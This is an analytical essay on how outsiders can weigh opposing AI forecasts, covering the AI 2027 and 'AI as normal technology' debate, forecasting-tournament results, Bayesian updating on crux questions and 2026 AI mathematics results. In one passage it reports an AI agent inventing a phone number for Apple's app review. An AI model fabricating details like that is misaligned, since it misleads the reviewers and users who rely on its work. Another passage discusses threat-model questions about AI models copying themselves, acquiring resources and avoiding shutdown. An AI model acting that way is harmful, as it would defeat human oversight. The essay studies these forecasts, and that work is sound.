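The essay lists 11 points of agreement. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which the writers define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They also think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. In early 2029, they say, the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, with most people still employed and AI unable to discover new science independently. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have already cast doubt on the prediction about scientific discovery.

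All of them want the law to require companies to disclose their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government.

The writers left many disagreements standing, often directly beneath the point they agreed on:

| What both sides accept | What the *AI 2027* authors add | What Narayanan and Kapoor add |
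|---|---|---|
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Some of these scores are important evidence of how close automated AI research is | High scores don't mean that AI can replace people at their jobs |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| Nobody has solved alignment | Strong AGI makes a solution extremely important, because other controls will fail | Other ways of controlling AI will help manage its effects |
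| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Automated AI research could cause one | A lack of real-world data, among other things, could prevent one |

The essay also gives median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI, which were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. When *AI 2027* came out, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, all later than the story's timeline. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, progress in 2025 on measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as in the story. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for strong AGI, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

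They also accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. This is a real commitment, but it may be hard to enforce because they have argued elsewhere that people won't necessarily know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it.

Otherwise the essay contains little about what would change anyone's mind. One reader asked in a comment what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants a similar question in 2023, and the five writers could have answered the reader's question with numbers.

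### What the debates brought out

In November 2024, well before the essay, Kokotajlo and Narayanan were guests together on *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, an Undark podcast episode that aimed to find common ground without forcing agreement. After the two forecasts appeared, Kokotajlo debated Narayanan and Kapoor separately, and Lifland debated Kapoor. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of the debate between Lifland and Kapoor, both thought artificial general intelligence would not come overnight, although they expected it at very different times.

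Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated for about 70 minutes on Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). There was no vote, and they often questioned each other directly. Early on, Narayanan said that 2027 would look more or less like 2025. Kokotajlo agreed, because *AI 2027* has AI advancing rapidly inside the companies before it changes the economy. This exchange, a month before the CSET workshop, showed why it would be hard to find a near-term disagreement.

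About halfway through, one of the hosts said he couldn't find the disagreement because there was "a lot of agreeing going on". Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan didn't expect superintelligence soon and didn't think it would transform the economy very fast if it came, and Narayanan agreed.

Narayanan argued that businesses would be careful with AI because mistakes cost them money. He cited Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave out wrong information. He expected AI to bring only slight improvements in most fields, so companies would gain little by taking large risks. Kokotajlo called this a crux. He accepted that companies were often cautious at the time but expected the gains from superintelligence to be huge in many fields. He also thought that fear of losing to China would lead the US president to set caution aside.

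Kokotajlo got the clearest answers by asking Narayanan to imagine that very powerful AI did arrive by the end of 2027. Narayanan said that his timelines would have been massively wrong, and that "we're in a bad place" if research on controlling AI had not sped up too. Kokotajlo said that he would be much more optimistic if the world had another 15 years to prepare. Each man's view moved toward the other's when he imagined the other's timeline. This suggests that the arrival date is at least part of a double crux, although Narayanan also doubts that superintelligence is a coherent idea.

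The debate shows an outsider why the two men reach different conclusions, which the essay mostly doesn't do. But the useful exchanges depended on Kokotajlo's questions, and with a less patient opponent, the host's demon might have taken up more of the hour. Listeners also had to work out which of many claims mattered, and some of the most important ones came near the end.

The essay gives outsiders firmer statements to check later. Kokotajlo said in the debate that the world would probably have a self-sustaining robot economy by 2030. Five months later, he signed a statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and gave 2030 as his median. Comparing the two statements shows how much his forecast had slowed, a shift the essay records only in a footnote.

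The essay and the debates do not replace each other, and the essay probably depended on the debates. Carlini drew on earlier conversations when he drafted it, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such conversations to written rebuttals because each side can ask questions immediately. They favor private conversations that the participants edit before publication, so that people feel freer to ask "stupid questions". Kapoor and Kokotajlo have also appeared together at a live show of another podcast, *Hard Fork*, so the essay did not replace public argument between them (Hard Fork's *Differing Visions of an A.I. Future*).

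### Can opponents agree only by being vague?

Writers who disagree can often find a sentence vague enough for both to sign. Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gave reasons to expect this problem. They described their own view and that of *AI 2027* as two coherent worldviews with different ideas of how technology affects society, so anyone who combines parts of each may end up with a contradictory position.

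Narayanan and Kapoor had also found that they and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, have different cruxes. The group's written reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, which then improves AI further, the key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is not a crux for them. They argue that even if it happened, it could not remove the obstacles outside the technology, such as slow institutions and the need to learn from the real world. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, so it would shift their view but not overturn it.

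Even questions about the future mean different things to the two sides. The team behind *AI 2027* keeps asking what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview, because people's choices could lead to very different futures.

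Some of the wording in the joint essay fits this objection. All five writers agree that AI will be "(at least) as big a deal as the internet", but the words in brackets allow for human extinction. One heading states that AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems. The text beneath it covers only current AIs, and a footnote adds that the *AI 2027* authors might favor handing over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe. Another footnote qualifies the agreement that AI will be normal until strong AGI, because the same authors think AI may stop being normal somewhat earlier.

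Other points are much harder to dismiss. The *AI 2027* forecasters had the most to lose by agreeing that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and they say they agree "only barely". An outsider should give their signature on that forecast more weight than that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who never expected strong AGI so soon. The demands for audits and whistleblower protection are also specific enough for a legislator to act on.

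Narayanan and Kapoor thought it more important for opponents to agree on policy than on beliefs, and two people can support the same audit for different reasons. They never presented the statement as a middle position. But a reader who sees 11 agreements and skips the footnotes could easily conclude, wrongly, that little separates the two sides.

Both sides may also have looked for disagreements in the wrong period, since they agree fairly well about the next few years but interpret the present very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are costly, and cite a sepsis-detection tool that performed badly in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions, often without their institution's involvement. Both facts can be true, and the two sides could jointly study how doctors use AI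 and how much it changes their decisions without waiting until 2030.

### A pilot survey on faster AI progress

Kokotajlo had divided his disagreement with Narayanan into two questions, how soon superintelligence would arrive and how fast it would change the economy. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on a similar pair of questions. They asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would become three times faster and how that would affect society.

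The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling both the computing power used to train a model and the efficiency of its algorithms quadruples effective compute. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

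The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When they imagined that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Both groups thought they would learn little if AI beat people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected this by 2027.

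METR concludes that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, but this holds only if AI succeeds at them. By the averaging rule for forecasts, someone who would rise from 8% to 18% after a success must fall below 8% after a failure. If she gives success a 30% chance, she would fall to 3.7%. An expert who would rise only from 20% to 20.5% after a success would stay at almost 20% after a failure, so the gap between them would widen from 12 points to about 16. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly, but judging by METR's figures, only a success seems likely to bring the groups together.

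The groups were much further apart on the effects of faster progress. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The median superforecaster gave each event less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

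METR describes these results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and some participants' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Even so, the pattern resembles Kokotajlo's summary of his debate with Narayanan and the results of the 2023 study, in which participants who agreed that powerful AI was coming still disagreed about what it would do. If a larger survey finds the same pattern, better tests of AI's research ability could reduce disagreement about speed but leave most of the disagreement about danger unresolved.

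### The promised metrics and the skeptics' position now

At the end of the joint essay, its writers said they were working together on metrics that would show early on whether the world was heading for the future in *AI 2027* or the one in *AI as Normal Technology*. They do not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

The nearest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that tests AI on long, messy real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) introduced it. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, as did Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organize the CSET workshop. No one who wrote *AI 2027* took part. In the first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The agent also invented a phone number for the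 review process.

A later CRUX test came closer to what the two sides disagree about. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished research papers, six days each and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, kept using approaches that weren't working, and stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

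Bias among the graders is unlikely to explain the result, although they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and across dozens of rounds none of those reviews recommended acceptance. A second AI system, tested on one of the papers, failed in much the same ways. However, Kirgis and colleagues tested only two research questions, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

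This result illustrates the problem that Toner and colleagues described. It fits both the Amdahl's law model, in which AI speeds up engineering and people remain the bottleneck, and *AI 2027*, in which AI automates coding before the rest of research. To learn more from the next test, the two sides would have to write down beforehand when they expect an agent to produce an acceptable paper, and how their forecasts would change if one did.

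The skeptics now give recursive self-improvement more attention. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they barely discussed it because it was not a crux for them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement the first item on the agenda of their new research organization, STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They want regular tests to give them early warning if they are wrong.

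Their main forecast is still that people and organizations will set the pace at which AI transforms society. But they now distance themselves both from those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and from those who want to protect existing institutions from change. An outsider who takes "skeptic" to mean someone who thinks AI is overhyped would misunderstand them.

They illustrate the difference with medicine. Some people predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that trials are a bottleneck but ask whether new methods and better regulation could make them faster. If trials sped up, they could credit the reforms, while the *AI 2027* forecasters could say that AI had overcome another bottleneck.

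## What later events tell an outsider about the recorded forecasts

An event that both sides can explain afterwards changes few minds on either side. But if each side recorded in advance how likely it thought the event was, an outsider can shift some of her trust to the side that gave it the higher probability.

The best crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would leave the median concerned participant's risk estimate at 25%. An outsider who doesn't know which camp to trust would learn much more from it, because one camp had given it a one-in-four chance and the other a one-in-a-hundred chance.

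### How a "yes" would double an outsider's estimate

Suppose the outsider starts by trusting both camps equally. The medians that Rosenberg and colleagues report imply an overall risk of catastrophe for each camp:

- concerned: 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 22.8% = 23.4%
- skeptics: 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.11%

The average is 11.7%, which is her starting estimate.

Now suppose evaluators report that AI models have all three abilities. Judged by the camps' own numbers, this was 25 times as likely if the concerned camp is right. Her odds on each camp change by that ratio:

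odds on the concerned camp after = odds before × (concerned P(C) / skeptics' P(C))

The odds go from 1:1 to 25:1, so she now puts 96% of her trust in the concerned camp. Her new estimate is 0.96 × 25% + 0.04 × 1%, or about 24%.

If 2030 ends without such a finding, the ratio is 0.75/0.99, so her trust in the concerned camp falls to 43%. Her estimate becomes 0.43 × 22.8% + 0.57 × 0.1%, or about 10%.

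So the answer could double her estimate because it changes whom she believes, even though it would hardly move the median concerned participant. On the value of information measure, the question scores about 2.5% of the most she could learn, compared with medians of 1.35% among the concerned participants and 0.9% among the skeptics.

In a related calculation, Rosenberg and colleagues combined one camp's probability that an event would happen with the other camp's predicted reaction, to see how much each side should expect the other to learn. Going by the medians, the concerned camp should expect skeptics to learn about 120 times as much from this question as the skeptics expect to. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such gaps are opportunities for a bet.

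An outsider can apply the same rule to questions that have no obvious connection with danger. One was whether information technology and communications companies would make up more than 70% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at the start of 2030. The median forecast was 20% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. The answer would not change the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe, but a "yes" would raise the outsider's from about 9% to 23%. That seems far too large a change to base on share prices, so the calculation must rest on assumptions that are too strong.

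### What the calculation assumes

One problem is that the medians come from different people. A person who now puts the risk at 25% can't coherently expect to stay at 25% after a "yes" and fall to 22.8% after a "no", since the two have to average 25%. Using the actual forecasts of Blake and Yael, the median pair, avoids this. An outsider who trusted them equally would start at 11.6% and go to 20.7% after a "yes". Yael had thought a "yes" about twice as likely as Blake had, so the outsider would then trust Yael more, which accounts for about four points of the rise. About five points come from Yael's own expectation of becoming more worried.

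The outsider may have reasons to trust one camp more than the other. If she starts with 10% of her trust in the concerned camp, her estimate begins at 2.4%, and a "yes" raises it to 18.6%. An outsider who leans toward the skeptics therefore has more reason to watch for this finding than one who leans toward the concerned camp.

| Assumptions | Before | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
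| Camp medians, equal trust | 11.7% | 24% | 10% |
| Camp medians, 10% trust in the concerned camp | 2.4% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| Blake and Yael, equal trust | 11.6% | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| Medians from a ten-minute version of the question, equal trust | 7.7% | 19.5% | 4.6% |
| Camp medians, equal trust, a one-in-five chance that near-term success matters for 2100 | 11.7% | 15% | 11% |

Even the outsider's starting estimate depends on how she combines the camps' risk estimates. If she multiplied their odds and took the square root, as in calculating the value of discrimination from forecasts of a crux, she would start at 1.8% instead of 11.7%.

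The last row of the table deals with the most important assumption, that a correct forecast about evaluators in 2030 is evidence of being right about 2100. The concerned camp might be right about how soon AI will acquire these abilities but wrong about what happens next. If the outsider sees only a one-in-five chance that success on the first question has any bearing on the second, a "yes" raises her estimate to 15%. If she sees no connection, her estimate still rises, to about 13%, because both camps said they would be at least as worried after a "yes" as after a "no".

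There is little evidence about how strong this connection is. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecasting some questions about world politics beat simple extrapolation even 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. Those questions were about how states slowly change, so the results may not apply well to a technology that has existed in its present form for only a few years.

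### The first scores from the 2022 tournament

A larger set of results comes from the 2022 tournament, which also included many near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the scores.

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. This table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

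| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

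Each of these results was between two and four times as likely under the experts' forecasts. The results aren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who misjudged that would probably miss on every one. An outsider would therefore be wrong to multiply the four ratios, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. Like the opinions of Goldman's hundred loyal followers, four results with a common cause are only slightly stronger evidence than one, so the ratio is nearer to 3 to 1.

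The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on the climate questions. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological progress in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general habit of expecting fast change.

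Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were nearly equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. An outsider choosing between a famous forecaster on a stage and the median of an anonymous group should usually prefer the median.

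The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of the various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero. An outsider who looked to the most accurate forecasters for a view of 2100 would find them spread across the range of opinion.

These results show only that short-run forecasting skill, as measured so far, doesn't favor either side. Such skill could still be useful for long-run questions. The measure may also be unsuited to this dispute, which is about whether AI will cause a sharp break with the past. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the no-change rule did so well. A test on which "nothing changes" is usually the right answer provides little evidence about who would foresee a sharp break.

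The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, more than any AI result so far.

### AI and the unsolved problems of mathematics

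At least one of the 2023 crux questions already appears to have an answer. Participants forecast whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. An AI system counts as "responsible" if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judges that someone found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

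In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company also published a version of the proof that a computer can check. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the system on all six remaining problems at once and expected it to solve none. The number of AI agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and they worked for about 88 hours.

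Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result "massive" but "not without controversy". The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Pioneer reported that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it became public, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Whether their data helped matters a great deal for who deserves credit, but less for the 2023 question, which is about whether people found the key pieces by prompting an AI. The answer can be yes even if the AI learned from mathematicians.

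In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

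The programs' agreement is unusually good evidence for an outsider. She can't follow a proof in number theory, and Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks don't explain this one either. But programs written by different people in different languages would be very unlikely to all accept a false proof. Their agreement therefore counts as evidence in the way Goldman said the agreement of loyal followers does not.

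How much of the work Claude did is harder to determine. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described steering the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Open Philanthropy panel would not need to settle whether that makes Claude responsible, because a single problem is enough and the Navier–Stokes case is clearer.

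Both camps had thought a "yes" unlikely, but it came more than three years before the deadline. The median skeptic had given it 20% and the median concerned participant 10%, so the camp less worried about AI had thought a "yes" more likely. Participants had only ten minutes for the question, so they left little explanation. The skeptics may have seen proving theorems as a narrow skill that could improve quickly without making AI dangerous.

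Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The participants in 2023 mostly didn't expect such a result to be a warning sign. It was a weak crux for both camps: its value as a crux was zero for the median skeptic and about 0.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. The median forecast of catastrophe, conditional on such a result, was 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned group.

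Strangely, the outsider's calculation implies that she should be much less worried about catastrophe because AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics sooner than almost anyone expected. The skeptics had given this event twice the probability that the other side had, so she should put two-thirds of her trust in them and lower her estimate of catastrophe from 11.7% to 6.7%.

The skeptics were closer on one question about mathematics, which is weak evidence about whether AI will seek power or whether people could stop it. Before shifting her trust, an outsider needs to ask how closely a question bears on the reasons the camps give for their views on catastrophe. The replication question bears on those reasons much more closely, because many skeptics said the case for concern lacked a real demonstration of dangerous abilities.

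Even on mathematics, the record is mixed. In the tournament, experts gave the Olympiad gold of 2025 nearly four times the probability that superforecasters did. In 2023, the skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters from that tournament, gave the solution of a Millennium problem twice the probability that the other side did. GPT-4 came out between the two sets of forecasts and may have changed the forecasters' expectations.

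Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether conditional forecasts are accurate, and that people who make them have no clear way of learning when they were wrong. Because the condition in the resolved question has occurred, the institute can now test those forecasts by asking the same 22 people for their current estimates and comparing these with what they had predicted. The comparison would be rough, since much else has happened since 2023, but a skeptic who had predicted no change and is now at 5% would have learned something about their cruxes.

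A participant could also say publicly whether they had changed their mind, but outsiders could check this against the original numbers only if the participant revealed their alias.

### Replication and shutdown

The other questions that matter most to an outsider are easier to misread. The one labelled "evidence of misalignment" is the ten-minute version of the replication question, and it requires METR itself to find all three abilities in a model. A model that misbehaves in some other way, such as by lying or disobeying, doesn't count, and neither does one that shows only one or two of the abilities.

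The one-hour version is broader because a project similar to METR's can also supply the finding and the deadline is the last day of 2030. Both changes should make a "yes" more likely, yet the concerned group's median fell from 40% on the short version to 25% on the long one. The long version's requirement for realistic testing may explain part of the drop, and participants may also have thought harder. The outsider's starting estimate therefore depends on which version she uses, as the table above shows.

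It is uncertain whether any evaluator's findings would already satisfy all three conditions. A panel might first have to decide whether the evaluating project was similar enough to METR's. Dozens of strangers could not confirm that judgment on their own computers in a day, as they could with the Riemann proof.

If an outsider knows of no such finding, that is only weak evidence so far. If a "yes" had been equally likely in every month from June 2023 to December 2030, the concerned camp's median implies a chance of just under 12% that it would have come by now, and the skeptics' median implies less than 0.5%. The absence of a finding is therefore almost as likely on the concerned view as on the skeptical one. It should lower her trust in the concerned camp from 50% to about 47%, and her estimate of catastrophe from 11.7% to about 11%. Most of the evidence will come either suddenly, from a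 positive finding, or gradually, as the remaining years pass without one.

### A forecast that both sides signed

The joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025 gives outsiders a different kind of record, because both sides signed the same forecasts. One forecast, that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science", looked doubtful within a year of publication.

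Whether the forecast has already failed depends on what "independently" and "science" mean. There are better examples of independence than the Riemann proof. Torres summarizes reporting that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. For Navier–Stokes, people chose the problems and paid for the computing, and the agents then spent more than three days finding a proof. A human researcher given a famous problem, a salary and a library would still get credit for an independent discovery.

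Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that by "science" they meant work that depends on contact with the real world. In chemistry or medicine, an AI system would have to wait for experiments and interpret noisy results, whereas a mathematical proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check whether each step is valid. The weak research papers that AI agents wrote in the CRUX test also suggest that open-ended research is harder for them than proving a stated theorem.

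But the essay did not exclude mathematics or define science. It is hard to believe that the five writers, if asked in November 2025, would have predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem within a year and called that consistent with their forecast. The most reasonable verdict is that the forecast has failed for mathematics and remains open for the experimental sciences. Waiting until 2029 will not change the result for mathematics, since AI is unlikely to lose the ability.

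Later events also cast doubt on another statement in the essay. The writers expected that until strong AGI arrived, AI would mostly function as a tool and "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". They did not define "long periods". Eighty-eight hours of work by thousands of agents exchanging millions of messages would have seemed long to most people in 2025, although a skeptic could answer that a scientist's project lasts for years.

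The writers hedged some of the essay's other predictions too heavily for them to fail in this way. They thought it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also said none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. An outsider can't learn from either statement what they thought would probably happen. The forecast about scientific discovery was more useful because it could turn out wrong.

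Agreement between opponents protects only against biases they don't share. Before these proofs, an outsider had good reason to trust a forecast about scientific discovery that opponents had signed together. But all five writers had watched the same models struggle with the same tasks in 2025 and had spent months talking to one another, so their views on the near future were much less independent than their disagreement about the long run suggested. Opponents also shared mistakes in the larger 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about extinction, yet both expected too little of AI and too much of green technology. When two opposed camps agree on a forecast, an outsider should ask whether they relied on the same evidence.

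The failed forecast also gives her little reason to believe one side over the other, since both signed it. It would have helped if each side had recorded a probability. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who expect strong AGI sooner, would probably have given AI a better chance of making discoveries by early 2029 than Narayanan and Kapoor. If the forecasters had said 40% and Narayanan and Kapoor 10%, the proofs would have favored the forecasters by 4 to 1, provided mathematics counts as science. Without those numbers, she can guess which side the proofs favor but not by how much.
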